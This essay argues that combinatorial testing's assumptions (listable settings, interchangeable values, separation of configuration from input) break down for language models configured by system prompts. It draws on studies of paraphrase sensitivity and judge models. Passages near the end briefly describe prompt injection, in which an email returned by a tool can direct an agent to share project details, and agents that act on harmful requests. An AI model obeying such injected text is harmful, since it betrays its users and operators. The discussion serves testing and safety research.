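# Why combinatorial testing assumptions break down for language models configured by instructions

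## What does combinatorial testing promise, and what must be true for the promise to hold?

Combinatorial testing is a method for checking software that can be configured in many ways. A web application, for example, may have to run on several operating systems, browsers and databases. Each of these choices is a setting (also called a factor, parameter or variable in the testing literature), and a configuration assigns one value to every setting. The number of configurations is the product of the number of values each setting can take, so there are soon too many to test. Combinatorial testing uses a much smaller set of configurations, chosen so that every combination of values for any small group of settings appears at least once.

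*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a simple example. Three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases make 72 possible platforms. Ten tests cover every combination of two components, 18 cover every combination of three, and 36 cover every combination of four. Covering every combination of all five takes the full 72.

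A t-way combination is a choice of values for t of the settings. For example, "Linux with Firefox" is a 2-way combination. A covering array of strength t is a set of test configurations in which every t-way combination appears at least once. Testers usually write it as a table with one row per test and one column per setting. Pairwise testing uses covering arrays of strength 2, such as the ten platforms above.

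A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. Companies turn such a model into a product largely by writing instructions for it. The operator is the person or company that configures the model and offers it to users. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. An airline's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only bookings, to stay polite and never to promise a refund. The product's configuration is everything fixed before a request arrives: the system prompt, the tools, the permissions, the filters and the model version. Some settings are structural factors, which have a short, enforceable list of values, such as whether the model may call the refund tool. Others are wording factors, which are written in free text and have values nobody can list,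 such as the sentence about politeness. These products resemble configurable software closely enough that testers have already tried covering arrays on language models, as Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*.

### Ten options and about thirteen tests

The standard NIST example is a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold, italic and underline, that the user can switch on or off. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten options, and each set of three has 2³ = 8 on/off patterns, so there are 960 three-way combinations. Each test sets all ten options and therefore covers one pattern for each of the 120 sets. Eight tests would cover all 960 combinations if none were repeated, but some repetition is unavoidable, and the array that Kuhn and his co-authors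 print uses 13 tests.

Thirteen tests are one more than necessary. For any one option, the tests with it switched on must contain every pairwise combination of the other nine, or some three-way combination would be missing. The same is true of the tests with it switched off. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) gives the known formula for the pairwise case. N tests can cover at most C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉) on/off options, which is 4 options for five tests and 10 for six. Nine options therefore need six tests, so ten options at strength 3 need at least 6 + 6 = 12. *Structures and Lower Bounds for Binary Covering Arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) describes a 12-test array for eleven options. Deleting one column leaves an array for ten, so the minimum is exactly 12.

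Pairs alone are cheaper still. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, cover every pair of ten on/off settings in six tests, using a construction that they credit to Kleitman and Spencer. One test switches everything on. In the other five tests each option is on exactly twice, and no two options are on in the same two tests. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the construction gives:

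| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain all four on/off patterns. Both options are on in test 1. Each is on in some test where the other is off, because no two options are on in the same pair of the last five tests. Together, two options are on in at most four of those five tests, so at least one test has both off. But the three-way combination "A on, B off, C on" occurs in none of the six tests, so they would miss a fault that needs exactly those three settings.

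For n settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings grows roughly as vᵗ log n. Because growth in n is only logarithmic, systems with many settings remain practical to test. Kuhn and his co-authors describe a panel of 34 switches with about 17 billion possible positions, for which 33 tests cover every three-way combination and 85 cover every four-way combination. The number of tests rises much faster with t. Nine settings of an Android phone, with three to five values each, give 172,800 configurations, and arrays of strength 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 need 29, 137, 625, 2,532 and 9,168 tests. The number of tests also rises quickly with v, and the NIST guide advises testers to use at most eight or ten values per setting.

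The same arithmetic applies to an operator considering ten optional sentences for a system prompt. There are 1,024 possible prompts, and twelve or thirteen tests cover every three-way combination of sentences. What a passed test implies about the untested prompts depends on conditions that this arithmetic does not cover.

### The guarantee

A failure's trigger combination is the smallest set of setting values whose presence makes the failure occur. In an example from Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, a program runs a faulty line only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, so the trigger combination has two members.

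Suppose every failure in a system has a trigger combination of at most t values and occurs whenever that combination is present. A covering array of strength t then exposes every failure, because each t-way combination appears in some row, so at least one test contains the trigger. If all the tests pass, this proves, without relying on probability, that no failure of this sort exists in any configuration, including the great majority that nobody ran.

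In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo wrote that if combinations of n or fewer parameters can trigger all the faults, testing every such combination is "effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing". They attached the conditions that the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and that the variables have a small set of discrete values. NIST still uses the phrase, but in the June 2024 version of its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* it adds "within reason" and concedes that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

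Exposing a fault also requires somebody to notice the wrong result, so testers must know what the correct result of every test would be. They call this the oracle problem. A crash is easy to spot, but detecting a wrong number in a report may require a separate mathematical model of the program. Testers must then find the cause, and a failing test of ten options contains 120 triples, any of which might be responsible. They usually look for combinations that occur in failing tests but in no passing test, which often leaves several candidates. These difficulties affect most kinds of testing, and the guarantee does not cover them.

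### The interaction rule

The guarantee is useful only if a small t is enough, and the case for that is empirical. According to the interaction rule, one or two settings trigger most software failures, and very few failures need more than six. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In figures that NIST later compiled, single values triggered 68 per cent of the NASA failures, and one or two values together triggered 93 per cent. The shares were 66 and 97 per cent for recalled medical devices, 29 and 76 for an early version of a web browser, and 17 and 62 for network security software, so pairwise testing alone can miss many failures. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, reported no failure involving more than six variables across the systems collected. One explanation is that most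 branches in code depend on only one or two variables. Of 7,685 branching conditions in avionics software, 74 per cent tested one variable and 94 per cent at most two. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, closely reproduce the observed distribution of failures from assumptions about such branches and about the combinations that testing reaches. However, only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and a fault report exists only where somebody met the failure and worked out its cause, which probably favours simple triggers. The pattern is still consistent across quite different programs, but Kuhn's 2023 slides list whether it also holds for autonomous systems as an open research question.

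### Eight assumptions

The two conditions of 2004 summarize eight assumptions on which the deduction and its everyday use rest.

1. The tester can list the settings and their values. Qin and colleagues make this the formal starting point of the method, the input parameter model: a set of parameters, a finite set of values for each, and any constraints that forbid particular combinations. A value that the tester left out of the model appears in no test, and the guarantee does not extend to it.

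2. Values within one class are interchangeable. A clock has 1,440 minutes in a day, far too many values for an array, so the tester divides them into classes and picks a representative of each. For a program that admits staff between 9 am and 5 pm, 4:00 am and 7:03 am ought to behave alike. The NIST guide shows how this can go wrong with a cash machine that should allow withdrawals up to and including $300. The programmer has written "less than 300", so $299 and $300 belong to the same class in the specification and only $299 goes through. Testers add extra values at the boundaries for this reason, which helps where they know the boundaries.

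3. Settings are separate from input. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the testing of configurations, where the same suite of tests runs on each configuration in the array, from the testing of inputs, where the array supplies the data itself. The first approach presumes that a setting keeps its value whatever input arrives. It also leaves the inputs to the suite: a failure that needs two settings and one unusual request will appear only if the suite happens to include such a request.

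4. Triggers are small. More precisely, no trigger is larger than the t that the tester has chosen, and nobody knows the right t in advance. Kuhn and colleagues, in the 2004 paper, proposed relying on the history of similar systems: if no failure there has ever needed more than four conditions, test all five-way combinations. Guessing too low has a definite cost. Ten on/off options have 3,360 four-way combinations, and one test contains 210 of them, so any 13 tests must leave at least 630 untried.

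5. Nothing masks the failure. Masking occurs when one setting hides a failure that another combination would otherwise produce. Suppose that A and B together cause a crash in the six-test array above, except when C is on, because C makes the program skip the faulty code. A and B are both on only in tests 1 and 2, and C is on in both. Every test passes, although the array covers the pair. One can restate this as a three-way trigger, "A on, B on, C off", which shows that masking in effect makes triggers larger than they look. The NIST guide treats a visible relative of the problem, in which a test cannot run at all because two of its settings are incompatible. Simply deleting the test also discards the other combinations in that row. In the platform example, dropping the impossible test of Internet Explorer on Linux would also lose the only test of Linux with the newer network protocol.

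6. Outcomes repeat. The deduction needs the failure to occur every time its trigger is present, so that one run per row is enough. If the trigger produces the failure in one run out of ten, a single run of the right row misses it nine times in ten. For such systems the natural quantity is a failure rate, the probability that a given configuration and request produce an unacceptable output. Ordinary software has some of this trouble as well. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, separate easily reproduced "Bohrbugs" from elusive "Mandelbugs", and their analysis suggests that Mandelbugs involve more interacting factors. The 2004 condition about event sequences belongs here too, since a program whose behaviour depends on what happened earlier can give different results for the same settings. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft failed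 after such a series of events.

7. The system stays the same. A passed test is evidence about the program that ran, on the platform where it ran. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei open their account with components that work for months and then fail when usage jumps, for instance because somebody has installed the application on a different combination of hardware and database. A tester can rerun the array after each known change, at the price of the whole array each time. A change that nobody announces gives no such opportunity.

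8. Whoever chooses the configurations is not looking for failures. This one concerns the failures that remain when the other assumptions hold only approximately, as they always do in practice. If users arrive at configurations for their own reasons, a rare leftover failure does little harm. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, gives an example where that reasoning fails. A network simulator had 31,457,280 configurations, and an array of strength 4, with 752 tests, found 14 that locked the network up. Kuhn rated the risk of hitting one by accident as low and the risk of an attacker finding one as much higher, "because they are looking for it". The point about the attacker stands, but the estimate of the accidental risk looks too comfortable. Kuhn divided the 14 known failures by all 31 million configurations, most of which nobody had tried. Random sets of 752 tests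 on the same simulator locked up between 10 and 13 times on average. At that rate, if the random tests were a fair sample, more than one configuration in a hundred was dangerous.

Some violations of these assumptions are easier to detect than others. Running a test twice reveals an outcome that does not repeat. But with a missing value, a masked fault or a trigger of size t + 1, every test in the array passes, just as it would for a program without faults.

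### Two meanings of "interaction"

The word "interaction" has two senses in this literature, and confusing them causes errors. In software testing, an interaction is a trigger that needs several settings at once. In statistics, it is a departure from additivity, meaning the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Combinatorial testing inherited the word from the statistical design of experiments, and Kuhn's 2016 slides describe how its use changed. In a classical experiment, an interaction raises or lowers a continuous result, such as crop yield. In software, the result is pass or fail, and an interaction changes the path that execution takes through the program.

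The two senses agree for a deterministic fault with a two-way trigger. Neither setting alone causes a failure, so adding their separate effects predicts none, but the pair causes one every time. The senses can disagree when failures occur in only some runs. A system might fail in 1 per cent of runs with two options off, 10 per cent with either one on alone, and 55 per cent with both on. Each option alone adds 9 percentage points, so addition predicts 19 per cent for the pair, and the interaction effect is the remaining 36 points. But the pair is not a trigger in the strict sense, because 45 per cent of runs with both options on still succeed.

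The size of an interaction effect also depends on the scale. Analysts often convert probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1 and log-odds have no such limits. In the example, the odds of failure are 1 to 99 with both options off and 1 to 9 with either one on, so each option multiplies the odds by 11. Multiplying by 11 twice gives odds of 11 to 9, which is exactly the 55 per cent failure rate with both on. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so on the log-odds scale the two effects add and the interaction effect is zero. Because the same four probabilities show a large interaction on the probability scale and none on the log-odds scale, a claim that two settings "interact" is incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

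The two senses also call for different test plans. To measure an interaction effect, an analyst runs a factorial experiment, which tries all combinations of its factors, usually with repeated runs of each. A covering array needs each combination it covers only once and need not be balanced. In the six-test array, A and B are both on only when C and D are also on, so a change in the failure rate that seems to come from A and B together could also come from C or D. This doesn't matter when the aim is to trigger a fault that occurs every time, but it means the six tests can't be used to estimate how much A and B contribute.

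## Can the settings of a language model be listed?

A covering array needs an input parameter model, which is the tester's list of settings and their values. To write this list, the tester names the settings, divides the possible values of each into classes and picks one representative per class. Bryce, Lei and colleagues call this partitioning the base of all systematic approaches to testing, because it supplies the finite set of values that a test plan needs. Partitioning takes judgement even for ordinary software. NIST (2016), in guidance last updated in May 2026, recommends four to six values per parameter and advises against picking them at random. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) lists partitioning among the problems that the interaction rule does not solve.

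Combinatorial testing can still work when an input is free text. Simon Fraser University's *Black-Box Testing* reproduces an example from a 1988 article by Ostrand and Balcer, a command named FIND. The user types a pattern and a file name, and FIND searches the file for the pattern. Nobody can list all patterns, so the tester lists properties of patterns instead: whether the pattern is empty, whether it contains a space, and whether it is in quotation marks. Each property becomes a factor with two or three values. This works because the specification defines how FIND treats spaces and quotation marks, and because FIND follows the same steps to search for "john" as for "mary".

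### An airline's system prompt

Suppose an airline's system prompt reads, "You are an airline's booking assistant. Discuss only bookings. Be polite. Keep answers short. Never promise a refund." A tester might keep the first sentence fixed and treat each of the other four as an option that is on or off. That gives 16 prompts, and five tests cover every pair of options.

A second tester might decide that the refund rule will always be there and that its form matters more. This tester keeps three on/off sentences and adds three strengths for the refund rule ("try not to promise", "do not promise", "never promise"), two positions for it, and two layouts for the prompt (running text or a bulleted list). That makes 96 combinations. Both testers' lists are reasonable, and the prompt gives no basis for choosing between them. But the first tester's five tests include no bulleted prompt, because they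 all use the same layout. A claim that the tests cover every pair is therefore true only for the list the tester chose.

Software testers make such choices too, but the program limits them. A new option needs code that reads it, so the source code contains a complete list of options even if the manual doesn't. A sentence added to a system prompt, however, takes effect without any change to the program. If the airline adds "Reassure worried customers", it has created a factor whose value was "absent" in every earlier test, so no test has combined that sentence with the refund rule. Somebody can always write another sentence, so an operator can close the list only by restricting what can be added, for instance by allowing only approved sentences.

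Dividing instructions into classes causes a different problem. Any sensible scheme would put "Never promise a refund" and "Do not commit the airline to refunds" in the same class, so the tester would try only one of them, but the model might behave differently with the other.

### What real system prompts contain

Real prompts are much longer than this one. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four public collections into a corpus of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, 370 of them effectively unique. Prompts for chat assistants average 5,630 words and those for coding agents 3,878. A simple automatic classifier assigned 58 per cent of the words to tools and protocols, such as when to search the web or how to edit a file. It assigned 12 per cent to formatting and style, 7 per cent to memory and context, and 5 per cent to safety policy.

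The platform can enforce whether the refund tool is available, but a sentence about when to use the tool is free text, which the model may or may not follow. The large share for tools therefore doesn't show that most of a configuration consists of structural factors.

Many of the prompts are also hard to describe with neat factors. Patsakis and his co-authors found that 286 of the 407 files contain language asking for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 tell the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These may not be contradictions, since the two instructions can apply to different situations. But a factor "answer length" with the values "short" and "long" cannot describe a prompt that asks for both, because a factor's values must exclude each other.

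The corpus has serious limits. Outsiders extracted or reconstructed 376 of the 407 texts, and nobody can verify that they are complete. The researchers could compare a leaked text with Anthropic's published prompt for five Claude models. The published prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked texts average 20,215, and most of the additional text is about tools. For four of the models, 76 to 94 per cent of the five-word sequences in the published prompt also appear in the leaked text, but for the fifth only 38 per cent do. In an automated check, without independent human coders, the classifier was right on 35 of 48 sample passages and on only four of the six it had labelled as tool text. One person assigned the product types. The 58 per cent figure is therefore rough, though the length of the texts does not depend on the classifier.

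A list of factors also goes out of date quickly. The prompts Anthropic publishes change by an average of about 1,300 words between consecutive Sonnet releases and about 1,400 between consecutive Opus releases, counting additions and deletions.

Researchers who need a list of factors create one to suit their purpose. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 prompt components in ten categories, including role, style, emotion, scenario and safety, and combined them at random into 1,000 system prompts. They then ran three small open models in five languages and estimated what each category contributed. Instructions to reason step by step were associated with higher accuracy and consistency, and role and style instructions with lower. Safety instructions made no significant difference. None of the ten categories covers tools, although most of the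 words that Patsakis and colleagues classified were about tools. The estimates also treat all sentences in a category as interchangeable, but a tester would need to establish that they are.

### Too many values, or no usable classes?

A language model has a finite number of possible prompts, but there are too many to list. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and accepts only a limited number of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A lecture from Simon Fraser University describes input domains in general as "infinite or pragmatically infinite", and the difference between the two matters little in practice.

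Size alone is not the obstacle, however. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a tester can still do well with a few classes: positive, negative, zero, and values near the limits. The number of factors is no obstacle either. A leaked prompt of 20,000 words has perhaps 1,000 sentences. If each were an on/off option, the formula for pairwise arrays gives 14 tests to cover every pair. (Each test would leave out about half of the prompt, so it would resemble nothing that an operator uses.)

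Testers lack a set of usable classes for prompts. A class saves work only if the tester can tell which texts belong to it before testing and has a reason to expect them to behave alike. Grouping prompts by their results doesn't save work, because the tester has to run them all first. *Input Space Partitioning*, a textbook chapter, bases each partition on some characteristic of the program, its inputs or its environment. For prompts the obvious characteristic is meaning, so sentences that ask for the same thing would form one class. This partition would work well if models responded to meaning alone.

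### Do paraphrases behave alike?

Early measurements suggested that a language model can perform differently when the same question is reworded. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews these measurements, including a 2024 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, scored 45 points higher with the best wordings of the same questions than with the worst.

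*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on standard multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the text but not the correct answer. Word-level changes included typos, split words and deleted stopwords. Padding added spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt. Augmentation added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The figures below are percentage points of accuracy lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six benchmarks.

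| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

For most of these models, a clean paraphrase reduces performance less than a few typos do. Romanou and colleagues concede that the paraphrases may be unusually easy, because a language model wrote them and tends to standardize the language. Comparisons across columns also need care, since the worst result from many changes will look worse than the worst from a few. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so any randomness in the answers counts as sensitivity to wording. They therefore treat as an upper bound their estimate that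 changes of form account for up to half of the variation in a model's results.

Memorization may explain part of such losses. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, than on the originals, and only one did better. If the training data included the original wording, the loss reflects the models' earlier exposure to the questions. An operator's newly written system prompt would not have been in the training data, so rewording it would not cause this kind of loss.

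Other work finds stability on average. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models what they would attend to first, for example a dog or an unframed watercolour when it starts to rain. Across 262 reworded prompts and four models, the share of answers that put the living subject first did not shift reliably. The study claims robustness only for the rewordings it tested, which two judge models had screened. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether a model that holds its position under pressure in one phrasing also holds it in two others. Agreement between phrasings on single cases was only moderate in all four models, although the broad rankings stayed stable.

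### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring. A common method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of reading its answer. This can go wrong when a template leads the model to phrase its answer differently. Other methods search for a fixed answer format and mark a correct answer wrong if it is in another format. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, then had a second language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

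On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates under the old scoring. Using a model as judge reduced the standard deviation from 28 points to half a point. On a mathematics benchmark whose scorer already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results. These results are a strong objection to the older figures, and anyone quoting a gap of 45 points as a property of language models should first check how the experimenters scored the answers.

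It is a weaker objection to the worry about classes. Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73 per cent of the questions, and mixed for the other 27 per cent. The mixed share was 14 per cent for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy had barely moved, and 48 per cent on the harder GPQA Diamond. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes offset each other in the average. The models always chose the most likely next token, so chance should explain little of this. Hua and colleagues read the agreement as evidence of robustness, which it is for somebody ranking models. But if two wordings of the airline's refund rule fail on different requests, they are not interchangeable for the airline, even if their average accuracy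 is equal.

A model used as a judge is also configured by instructions, so its verdicts can depend on how they are worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this dependence in 25 models, using 880 items with fixed answer options. In one pair of instructions, the first asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether it was "accurate". Each model judged each item twice under each wording, so that the researchers could subtract the disagreement that occurred even when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five, by 5.7 for factual accuracy, by 4.5 for choosing the better response and by 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Much of the coherence figure reflects the five-point scale, since the loss was only 7.4 points when the ratings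 were reduced to "high" or "low".

If a judge's answers are random, with answer k having probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, the expected loss of agreement is ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)². Any difference between the two sets of probabilities makes the expected loss positive, so a statistically significant loss is unsurprising and only its size is informative. A judge that answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time under one wording and 80 per cent under the other loses only one point. Nearly all the judges ran at the setting that minimizes randomness, where a loss of 5.7 points means that roughly one verdict in eighteen changed.

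Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they withdrew an earlier version because of faulty items, that nobody independently checked whether the 40 pairs of instructions require the same judgement, and that the sample contains no OpenAI model. After they accounted for similarities between models from the same vendor, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy reliably exceeded two points, their threshold for practical importance. Even so, the fixed answer options make it hard to attribute these two losses to the scoring.

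The comparison is harder still for tasks without a correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) compares a baseline creative-writing prompt with five hand-written rewordings. Correlations between the resulting model rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. However, each model wrote only ten responses per rewording, so some of the disagreement is sampling noise.

### Which effects of wording are unstable?

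A covering array of low strength would be easier to defend if small groups of words had steady effects. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined this in 50 open models. They hid every possible subset of the words in a question and recorded v, the log-odds of the correct answer, each time. For two words the interaction effect is v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither). For any set S of words the definition becomes

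I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) v(S′), summed over all subsets S′ of S.

This is a statistical interaction on the log-odds scale. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone.

The researchers then compared these effects under five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When switching templates changed the answer, about half of the sizeable effects reversed sign. Effects involving at most a third of the words were the most stable, and those involving more than two thirds were the least stable. Instruction tuning, larger model size and worked examples in the prompt all reduced the instability, mainly for small groups of words.

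This gives some support to testing small combinations, because small groups of words have the most reproducible effects. But the words here belong to a question, and whole instructions may not behave the same way. The instability of the large groups may also come partly from arithmetic. The effect of a group of ten words is a sum of 1,024 measurements with alternating signs, so small unrelated shifts in the measurements can add up to a large change.

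### Are newer models less sensitive?

The commercial models seem to be more robust than small open ones to some kinds of change. In the *Brittlebench* figures, padding lowers the scores of the two small open models by 16 and 22 points, and those of the two commercial models by less than two. The difference is much smaller for typos and similar noise, which lower the small models' scores by 8.5 and 9.4 points and the commercial models' by 6.5 and 9.3. Romanou and colleagues therefore reject the idea that scale solves the problem. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss under word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

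Studies conflict on whether larger models are steadier. Qin, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were steadier within each family, while Bellibatlu and colleagues found no consistent order among three sizes of Qwen3. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests vision-language models that score behaviour against a written instruction, reports that larger models tend to be more sensitive to paraphrase. In the same study, explicit reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust. These studies measure different things, so their findings may all be correct, but they give an operator no basis for assuming that a larger model will respond consistently to paraphrases.

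Recency looks somewhat more promising as a predictor of stability. Among the 16 judges for which Bellibatlu and colleagues had reliable results on all four tasks, the newest Gemini model was the most stable, but the least stable was Llama 4 Scout, which is also fairly recent. The researchers draw no conclusion about age because the models also differ in vendor, size and training method. Raw agreement did improve within the Gemini line. An older Gemini Flash gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 69 per cent of the summaries, compared with 84 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The newer model's rating still changed for about one summary in six, although it also changed for about one in ten when the wording stayed the same.

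## Where does configuration end and input begin?

A web server reads its options from a configuration file when it starts. Visitors' requests arrive later and pass through different code, so a visitor who types the name of an option into a search box only searches for that word. Testers rely on this separation when they run the same suite of requests on each configuration in an array.

A conventional configurable program computes f_c(x), where the configuration c selects the function and the input x cannot change c. A language model instead computes F(c + x), where the plus sign means that one text follows the other. Both texts reach the same function F through the same channel.

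### How a chat template builds one sequence

The software that joins the texts is called a chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library that runs open models, starts from the fact that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. For the airline's assistant, the sequence comes about in these steps:

1. The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content.
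2. The template writes the messages one after another into a single text, usually with the system prompt first. Markers show where each message begins and which role it has.
3. The template adds a description of each tool, such as the refund tool, with its name, purpose and arguments. As Hugging Face's *Expanding Chat Templates with Tools and Documents* explains, the model receives only this description and never the tool's code.
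4. If the application has looked up documents, such as the airline's fare rules, their text goes into the sequence too. Some templates reserve a place for documents, but many ignore that field, and the application must then put the text into a message.
5. The earlier turns of the conversation follow, and then the customer's new message.
6. A last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without this marker, some models continue the customer's message instead of answering it.
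7. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, the application runs the tool, adds the request and the result to the list, and builds the sequence again.

Only the system prompt and the tool descriptions existed before the customer arrived. After a few rounds of step 7, they may be a small part of the text.

The markers have no built-in meaning. The application decides where they go, but how the model treats the text after a marker depends on its training. Hugging Face's documentation gives the example of two chat models that were trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but use different markers, and it warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on a passage's style than on its marker.

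### Any message can act as a setting

Suppose the customer writes, "Please answer in French from now on." Every later answer should then be in French. The customer has changed a setting mid-conversation, with a sentence that the airline could have put in its system prompt.

A tester also cannot sort messages into settings and data in advance. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the same email, returned by a tool, contains no instruction in one context and an instruction to share project details in another. The airline's assistant could have the same problem with an old email in which a customer demands a refund. The email is only data if the customer asks for a summary of the correspondence, but it becomes an instruction if the customer writes, "Do what my email asks."

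A row of a covering array therefore describes only how a conversation starts. If the tester runs every request in a new conversation, which is the simplest way to run a suite, the results apply to that configuration with an empty history.

### What twenty ordinary tasks change

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, measured how much a harmless history affects the safety of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. They wrote 400 harmful requests for 16 simulated environments, such as a bank account and an email program. The agent received each request after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance, and another model judged whether the agent did harm or tried to. The safety rate is the percentage of requests on which the agent neither did harm nor tried to. The researchers tested seven open models with a plain system prompt,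 and again with two added sentences instructing the model to prioritize safety and refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Plain prompt, no earlier tasks | Plain prompt, 20 tasks | Safety prompt, no earlier tasks | Safety prompt, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7 | 57.8 | 14.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 87.7 |
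| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1 | 67.4 | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 61.8 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 94.8 |

With the plain prompt, every model was safer after twenty tasks, and a single task raised Llama 3.1 8B from 5.7 to 38.8 per cent. The safety prompt removed the difference only for Qwen3.5 9B.

The effect of the safety sentences also depends on the history. They add 9.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B at the start and 29.6 after twenty tasks, but for Qwen3.5 9B they add 25.5 at the start and only 11.4 later. Some of these differences depend on whether the effect is measured in points or in odds. For Llama 3.3 70B, the sentences add 37 points at the start and 26 later, but they multiply the odds of a safe response by nearly the same factor, about 5 at the start and 4.5 later.

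An operator who tests models only without history could choose the wrong one. With the safety prompt and no history, Qwen3.5 9B beats Llama 3.3 70B by 78.6 to 60.6 per cent. After twenty tasks, Llama leads by 87.9 to 78.8 per cent.

To find the cause, Sun and colleagues emptied either the earlier requests or the agent's earlier replies. Compared with a history of empty turns, the requests alone raised safety by 17 points on average and the replies alone by 8. The researchers hypothesize that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona". They also write that any preceding context helps, but in their own results Qwen3 30B became 10 points less safe after twenty empty turns.

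An agent that stops calling tools would also count as safe. Replacing the agent's replies with canned or random text lowered accuracy on ordinary tool use by as much as 29 points, so this may explain part of the safety gain in those cases. A genuine history left accuracy roughly unchanged, so the gains in the table probably reflect more than lost ability. The gains were smaller on two other safety benchmarks, averaging 23 and 8 points. The study covers no commercial models, and earlier work it cites found that hostile conversations make models less safe.

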